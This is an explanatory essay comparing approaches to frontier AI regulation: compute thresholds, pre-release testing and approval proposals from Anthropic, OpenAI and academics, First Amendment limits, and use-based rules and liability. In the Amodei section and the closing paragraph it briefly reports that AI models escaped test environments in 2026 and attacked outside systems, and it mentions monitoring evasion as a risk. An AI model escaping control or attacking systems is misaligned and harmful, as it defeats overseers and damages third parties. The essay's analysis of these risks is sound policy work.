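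Supporters of compute governance can answer that run-time computing needs chips too, so cloud companies could monitor it. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting run-time use and found that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. They work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Monitoring run-time use is also more intrusive than monitoring training, because a training run is one long job by one large customer, while run-time use consists of countless requests, many of them private. Cloud companies also could not monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

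### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large training run without repeating it. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, and the 400-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion of them. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the synthetic text takes another 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if both count under the law, the total is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model will probably not match the larger one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks the synthetic text covers.

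A strong model trained with little compute falls below a compute threshold whether its developer distilled it from another model or invented a better training method. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy. The owner of a strong model can make distillation harder by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, but it cannot stop a rival from inventing a better method.

### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

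In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a US federal law on AI safety, and debate turned to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that the largest companies could easily absorb. A law meant for the most powerful models could then protect the companies that make them from competition.

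Kaplan's disclosure came four days later and undercuts the comparison. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they are less than ten times above the proposed threshold, not a hundred times. A threshold of 10^26 would not cover them, and one of 10^27 would cover almost no models. Covering models of this strength would require a lower threshold or a different test.

Sacks's concern about cost is still fair, and a rough calculation shows who would be affected. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but hobbyists and most universities could not.

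A careless definition could also cover firms that spent far less than $14 million. If the count includes the original training run, a small company that fine-tunes a large open-weight model might be treated as having used all of that model's training compute. California's law avoids this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, the specified amount of computing. A federal law could copy that wording.

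A similar argument arose in 2024, when California was considering an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26. SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. The computer scientist Sara Hooker said there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended the threshold because it excluded models that, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm. This was a sensible defence when no publicly available model was above 10^26, but it no longer works for a threshold that excludes some models at the frontier.

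How much a low threshold hurts smaller firms depends mostly on which obligations it triggers. An employee might need an afternoon to notify a regulator that a $14 million training run is about to start, while a specialist team could need weeks to test whether the finished model can help someone make biological weapons. A law could require notice at 10^25 operations and reserve the tests for models that show some further sign of danger, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

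### Repairing the threshold

Lowering the threshold is the simplest repair, but the EU would have to divide it by six every year to keep covering the same level of ability. Starting from 10^25 in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, the threshold would have fallen to about 1.5 × 10^23 by December 2026. At the prices above, a run of that size costs around $200,000, which many university departments could afford. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason to raise a threshold over time instead. Another is that regulators may learn that models of a given size are safe. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger or only the most advanced models of the day.

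A regulator could instead use what Heim and Koessler call effective compute, which adjusts the FLOP count for better training methods. If methods have become six times as efficient since a chosen base year, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 3.6 × 10^25. This tracks ability more closely, but the improvement is hard to measure because developers keep their best methods secret.

Counting total compute would close other gaps. The total could cover a single model, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as pretraining, or all of a company's research, including experiments and abandoned models. Developers find better methods by running experiments, so a company's total may be a better measure of its potential than the size of any one run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate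 their computing power. The regulator would need that breakdown because serving a chatbot to a hundred million people also takes a great many chips, even if the model is mediocre.

Capability indices measure ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on a single scale. A model's results on a few tests of known difficulty are enough to estimate its score. A law could apply to any model above a certain score, however its developer trained it. But the developer cannot know the score until the model exists, so regulators would lose the early warning they get from regulating the training run. An overall score can also hide a dangerous speciality, such as excellence at virology in a model that is mediocre at most other things.

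Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure between the two in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods, and developers can forecast it using scaling laws. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models AI does.

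The California governor's November announcement recommends independent checks at every stage of training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such rules would apply during development and would not depend entirely on the size of one training run.

A revenue test addresses Sacks's objection more directly than a higher compute threshold would. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to the bill that became SB 53, to spare smaller start-ups. The final law uses $500 million for its heavier duties. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the combination of revenue and compute for giving the law a clear scope. The revenue test protects small firms whatever happens to the cost of training, but it also exempts a small firm that distils a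 powerful model for a few million dollars. Such a firm would also fall below every compute threshold now in force, and a regulator would have to test the finished model to find out how capable it was.

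## The case for testing and approval before release

Supporters of approval regulation want outsiders to test each finished model before release and someone other than the developer to be able to stop the release if the results are bad.

Release is the last point at which one decision covers every user, because until then a single company holds the model. A month after release, millions of people may be using it, and businesses may have built products that would break if it were withdrawn. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot undo the release.

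### Aircraft and medicines

Governments already require approval before sale for some products that can kill many people at once. In 1937 an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common strep throat treatment. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, opens with this case because US law then left safety testing to the manufacturer, much as it later did with AI.

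Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the US, Congress gave the agency more time and required clinical trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works with aircraft manufacturers from the design stage. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on ground and flight tests for the prototypes, and the manufacturer can sell the aircraft once the FAA is satisfied with the results. *Certified Safe* credits this process for the safety record of US commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, with over ten million flights a year.

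Approval before release has also failed badly. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a modification of an older design and left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. This case should concern AI developers, since nearly every model they release is a modification of an earlier one.

Requiring approval also changes how companies behave long before the regulator makes a decision. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. New drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product. The same incentive would probably work on AI companies, whose newest models attract the most attention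 and business.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and calls for a regulator modelled on the FAA. Until then, Amodei had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results.

He still thinks transparency was the right policy in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous, but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where unimportant requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work while the policy left out serious risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later.

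Amodei says this evidence now exists, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. His case was strongest for cyberattacks. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. The escapes from test environments later in the year have strengthened his prediction about AI acting on its own.

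The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold Sacks later attacked, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Such a company would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish the results when it released a substantially more capable model, and publish an overall risk report every six months. It would also have to protect its models against thieves and disloyal employees, hire people to try to break in, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

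The company would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage and give it access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own view. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. To stop companies choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

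The government could then act if the company had not completed the reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Depending on the case, it could fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem, or restrict a model already in use.

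Anthropic's framework is less like FAA regulation than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, whereas a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model without anyone's permission. Since the evaluator reviews a report that comes out twice a year, the public might be using a model for months before an outsider assessed it.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

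Eight days before Anthropic published its plan, OpenAI published a rival one, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, conduct a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before their release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had the staff and expertise.

CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. But OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models on their own systems, so companies that wanted government customers would have a reason to cooperate.

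OpenAI's plan went further than that week's White House executive order, which relied on voluntary checks. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the order also put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI preferred a civilian body.

Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's paper, that the evaluation would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with their releases. Developers would therefore have little reason to want a well-staffed CAISI. Publishing the evaluation might still deter a company from releasing a model that government scientists had called dangerous, because their report would be strong evidence in a later lawsuit. But Khan notes that OpenAI gives legal liability only a sentence or two and leaves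 lawmakers to work out a usable standard.

### Academic designs

*Certified Safe* follows aviation much more closely than either company does. A developer planning a training run above a high compute threshold would first apply for authorisation. The application would describe the model, the schedule, the abilities the developer expected to appear during training, and its security measures. The author wants this early check to guard against theft.

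During training, the regulator would monitor the run and write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions under which the developer could release it and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

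Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. A drug regulator can identify the product, because a molecule stays the same from trial to pharmacy. It knows which companies are developing drugs, can see that trials are taking place, and has decades of data on common dangers such as liver damage. It also relies on doctors and insurers, who make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely.

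AI fits these conditions poorly. Customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs fresh approval. A shelved model is also a file that someone could steal, whereas a shelved drug poses little danger. Regulators see far less of AI companies than of banks, which more than 60,000 government examiners oversee in the US. Carpenter and Ezell still leave open the possibility of approval. The cost of large training runs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise, and governments could build some of the missing institutions.

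Even drug regulators struggle to enforce duties after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of letting a developer release a model on a promise to test it later.

### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

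An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other federal department or agency could suspend a model.

The word "imminent" could make the power useless when it matters most. Suppose tests show that a model would let a biology student do the specialist work of making a dangerous virus. Misuse within a few years is foreseeable, but Commerce could not name an attacker or a date, so a judge might well refuse to act. If the developer then published the model's parameters, the government could do nothing about the copies once an attack became imminent.

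California's SB 53 uses similar figures, but only to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose. Such figures are much harder to justify as a condition for government action, because Commerce would have to prove in advance how large a disaster would be.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price.

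The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should not override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as its own framework. After the leak, the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

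An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill reflected the June framework. This is partly true, since the framework listed court enforcement as one option for preventing abuse of power. But the framework also suggested licensing evaluators and, in urgent cases, issuing temporary orders that would apply while a court reviewed them. Hashim does credit the draft with good security rules, and with provisions on models that escape and on automated research that improve on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

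Other federal proposals would also limit the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier House plan by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies, and that their proposal would also override state laws.

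The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | When outsiders test | If the government does nothing | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | From training onwards | The model stays unreleased | The regulator |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Before release | The developer can release after the deadline | Only the developer |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Regularly, but not necessarily before release | The developer can release | An agency, perhaps through a court |
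| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Periodically | The developer can release | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Only *Certified Safe* proposes approval regulation in the full sense. The difference matters most when test results are unclear, as they often will be with a new technology. An unclear result keeps the model off the market under *Certified Safe*, whereas the other three let the developer release it.

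### Delay, favouritism and the advantage to large companies

FDA reviewers take six to ten months to decide on a new drug. An AI developer may replace its model twice in that time. Amodei complains in the same essay that drug approval is too slow for the medicines AI will help to invent. He would limit the delay for AI models by confining the tests to four risks.

Delay also depends on staffing. Suppose five developers each submit a new model every two months (30 a year), and a team needs six weeks to examine one. Three teams can examine 26 models a year, so the queue grows by four a year. Four teams can examine 34, so the queue stops growing and each model reaches the public about six weeks late. Most users could tolerate that delay, but it might harm hospitals or security teams waiting for a better model. OpenAI's deadline rule avoids the queue by letting models through unexamined, much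 as the 1938 drug law did when the FDA ran out of time.

A government that can block models could also use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Anthropic's framework would require equal treatment of equally capable models, quick appeals to a court, and action only on the listed grounds. Supporters can add that political interference is already possible without a law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The government had also used older powers, including by issuing an export-control order in June. If officials will block models anyway, companies are better off with published criteria and a right of appeal.

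Companies could still influence a regulator that publishes its criteria. Khan warns that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, which will often be the companies it regulates. Ordinary US rule-making offers some protection, because an agency must invite public comment and give reasons for each change, but this takes time.

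Sacks's worry about costs for smaller firms applies to testing too. Khan calls the evaluation and audit requirements a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it starts to compete at the frontier. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending would exempt most start-ups, but they leave the same gap as California's revenue test. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in an industry with only a few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. If they are right, it would be hard to have both effective approval and strong competition.

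### The missing pass marks

An aviation inspector can look up the load a wing must bear, but there is no agreed standard for how much help from an AI with a biological weapon is too much. Khan notes that OpenAI does not define "severe risk", although several of its proposed duties depend on the term. There is also no accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements later, with the companies it will assess.

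Even a well-designed test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Researchers also dispute whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour after release.

Supporters reply that regulators in other industries did not start with complete standards either. The FDA's requirements developed alongside pharmacology, and its power to reject drugs gave companies a reason to produce better evidence. *Certified Safe* avoids a universal pass mark by having the regulator write requirements for each model, as the FAA does for each type of aircraft. This is a good answer for dangers that experts can already describe, such as helping an amateur make a known virus. It is weaker for loss of control, because the regulator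 would have to invent both the requirement and the experiment to test it.

Khan is more worried about the order in which Congress acts. It can abolish state laws in a day, but building the tests and training the evaluators will take years. If it abolishes the state laws first, neither level of government will have working rules in the meantime.

### Prior restraint

A US approval law would face a constitutional challenge that drug and aircraft laws mostly avoid, because pills and aeroplanes are not speech. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would endanger national security.

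Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was a prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

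Supporters of approval would rely on the second case. Their law would target what a model can do, such as break into a power company's computers, rather than any opinion it expresses. Unlike source code, which programmers read, a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. The government's position would probably be weakest against a developer who publishes an open-weight model with research explaining it, and stronger against a company selling access to a model on its own servers.

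If courts did treat release as speech, the design of the approval process would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief ban before the court ruled. The Court has also struck down permit systems that gave officials no definite standards, so a regulator without pass marks for its tests would have a serious problem.

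Some features of Anthropic's October draft that angered safety advocates would therefore help it survive a court challenge. The draft puts the burden of proof on the government and leaves the decision to a judge. Even the word "imminent" resembles the standard Justice William Brennan set out in the Pentagon Papers case, where he wrote that the government must prove publication would cause grave harm directly and immediately. Congress could keep the judge and the burden of proof but drop "imminent", and let Commerce block a release for a few weeks while the court decides. *Certified Safe*, which keeps a model off the market until the regulator is satisfied, would be much harder to defend.

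## The case for regulating uses

When regulators decide whether to approve a model for release, nobody yet knows what its customers will do with it. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, and a lapse of judgement that would be harmless in the poem could keep an applicant from getting a job. Supporters of use-based regulation would mostly leave the model itself unregulated and write rules for hiring, lending, medicine and other activities in which a bad answer does damage.

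Governments already have agencies that oversee most of the activities AI is used for. A bank examiner can recognize unfair lending whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. A new regulator of AI models would have to learn about lending, hiring and medicine all at once. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would therefore rely by default on the laws that already apply in each industry. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, would break AI into its components and reuse remedies that worked elsewhere, such as the price rules that US states and Congress imposed on railroads that carried coal.

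### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, much as electricity did, because companies must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They think most accidents will come from careless adoption by particular organisations, and that regulators will usually have time to respond.

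Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. A criminal planning to trick a company's employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise social media profiles and then write a persuasive email. A marketing department could make the same requests. The fraud is apparent only in the criminal's own program, which combines the steps, so the model cannot refuse the criminal without also refusing the marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in email filters, web browsers and staff training. Their argument is strongest when each request looks innocent on its own, and weaker for requests such as detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, which very few people have a good reason to want.

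Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for sector regulation comes from driverless cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and later closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause Waymo's success, and that the threat of losing a licence kept companies careful. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and the two also describe how social media companies faced little pressure to make their recommendation algorithms safer, partly because it is very hard to prove that an algorithm harmed someone. Hiring tools are more like social media than cars in this respect, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

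### What makes a use high-risk

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems largely by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and penalising them in unrelated matters, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems. Lighter transparency rules require, for example, that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no requirements.

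According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and biometrics. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory job, such as converting CVs to a standard format, unless it profiles people.

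A system's intended purpose depends on how the seller describes and markets it. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the seller's advertising invites high-risk uses. Having a person make the final decision does not keep it out either, because human involvement does not change what the system is for, according to Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

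California takes a different approach. Its rules, which start on 1 January 2027, cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains. An employer can avoid them by having a person review the tool's output and other relevant information, provided that person understands the tool and has the authority to overrule it. This rewards employers for supervising their software, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But a regulator then has to work out whether the reviewer is assessing the output or approving it without checking.

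### Who must do what for a hiring tool

Suppose an AI company sells access to a general-purpose model. A software vendor uses it to build a tool that scores job applicants out of 100, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The EU calls the vendor the provider and the supermarket the deployer. The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also calls the supermarket the deployer, but it calls the vendor the developer.

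| Company | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Give the vendor documents on what the model can and cannot do | Usually nothing, unless it knowingly supplies a component meant for such decisions |
| Vendor | Manage risks, check the data, test accuracy, design for human oversight, write instructions, assess and register the tool before sale, monitor it afterwards | Tell the supermarket about intended uses, known limits, types of training data and important updates; keep records for three years |
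| Supermarket | Follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge, monitor the tool, keep logs, inform staff and applicants | Tell applicants about the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days, help them correct wrong data, offer human review where commercially reasonable; keep records for three years |

The postponed EU duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027. Vendors will normally assess their own tools before sale, without an outside inspector. So although a tool's use triggers the duties, much of the checking happens before any employer has used it.

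The supermarket could also skip the vendor and tell an ordinary chatbot to rank the CVs. In the EU, that would probably make the supermarket the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a company becomes the provider when it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The supermarket would then have to do everything in the vendor's row of the table, for a model it cannot inspect. A store manager who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to realise that the supermarket has taken on these duties.

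Colorado's law does not cover a general chatbot if its terms of use forbid such decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. The chatbot company can therefore avoid the law's duties with careful marketing and a line in its terms. The supermarket probably can't avoid them, because it intends to use the chatbot for hiring.

### Divided knowledge

Suppose the scoring tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, which puts women returning from maternity leave at a disadvantage. The model developer has never seen the job or the applicants. The vendor could have tested for this problem, but may not know that the supermarket rejects everyone who scores below 60. The supermarket knows whom it rejected, but sees only their scores.

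In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) wanted the Act to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models that they can reach only through the developer's servers and so cannot fully observe or control. They also proposed softer commitments for model developers. The final Act instead relies mainly on documents and contracts. It requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Engler and Renda's stricter proposal would have solved more of the problem but would also have kept vendors away from many of the best models.

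Narayanan and Kapoor warn against the opposite mistake of making model developers responsible for uses they cannot foresee. Colorado tries to avoid this by requiring each company to pass information to the next one in the supply chain. The vendor must tell the supermarket about any update likely to affect the tool's results, and both must keep records, which can include version numbers. But a model developer that doesn't know its model is part of a hiring tool doesn't have to tell the vendor about changes, so the vendor may not find out about them.

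If a rejected applicant wins a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the vendor and the supermarket according to how much each contributed. The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to. Colorado voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large vendor could shift the whole risk to a small employer.

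Dividing fault can leave the applicant with less money. Suppose she wins $100,000 and the vendor, at 70% fault, is bankrupt. She may collect only $30,000 from the supermarket, unless another law makes it pay it all. Colorado's earlier AI law made the companies jointly liable, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A court also has to find out what went wrong. Lorica asks how anyone will tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the company using it. Expert witnesses could easily cost more than one applicant's claim is worth.

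### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The state postponed it until June 2026, and it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the risk management and impact assessment requirements and concentrates on notices, explanations and human review.

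The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then and published a draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the release of the final rules and the date the first duties apply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

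Companies may face little enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties, and until 2030 he or she must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra two-fifths of a full-time employee. Rejected applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws, and they should at least learn from the notices that software was involved.

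### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability regulates uses after the fact. Once someone has suffered harm, a court decides whether the company responsible must pay, so no one has to specify the safeguards in advance. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent ten injuries worth $500,000 each, a company that expects to pay for those injuries can avoid $5 million in payments by spending $2 million. It also has a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard. The same legal duty can apply to next year's model without an amendment to the law.

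Liability gives a company reason to buy the safeguard only if victims sue and win. If only one in five does, the safeguard saves the company $1 million and is no longer worth buying. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability may systematically undercompensate people who cannot afford lawyers and large groups whose members each lose only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the cause of a harm is often uncertain and that the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

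State governments can bring cases that individuals cannot afford. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The states may struggle with any claim that requires proof that ChatGPT caused a particular injury, because many things affect a person's mental health.

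Damages also cannot deter a loss larger than the company can pay. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an average of $500 million a year, so the company ought to install it. But the company can lose only its $20 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by $10 million a year. A company worth much more on the stock market would have the same problem, since its shares would probably collapse after such an accident.

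Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge careless companies higher annual premiums long before any accident. Lorica doubts that insurers can set sensible prices for risks with so little history. Insurers also have limited funds, so a government would probably have to pay for the largest losses.

### Unlisted uses, criminals and accidents in the laboratory

A general-purpose model has far more uses than a legislature can list. The suits against OpenAI mostly concern conversations, and a rule on hiring or lending decisions would not cover a chatbot that feeds someone's delusions. Colorado has a separate law for conversational AI services, and it may need others as people find new uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the value of broad lists. Within insurance, for example, one program may decide claims while another turns scanned forms into text, and the difference between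 these tasks may matter more than the difference between insurance and hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect better evidence of how people use AI and to require reports when it causes harm. That would help governments make new rules sooner, though some people would still be hurt before the rules were in place.

Criminals will ignore rules on use. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI, and it proposes putting defences where the harm would occur. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which would stop some would-be bioterrorists whether or not they had help from AI. Hospitals, schools and power companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own computers. The paper argues that restricting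 models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best ones.

A few months could still help a hospital with thousands of computers to repair. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that voluntary tests before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have invested far too little in these defences, which need money and cooperation from many separate organisations. If a country relied on these defences without funding them, its models would be unsafe and the systems they could be used to attack would remain vulnerable.

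Rules on use help least when a model does damage before it has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 attacked outside systems though no one had given them that trust. *AI as Normal Technology* relies on the same downstream defences for such cases, and better-protected targets would have been harder to break into. But isolating the test computers would have been far easier than preparing every possible victim for an attack.

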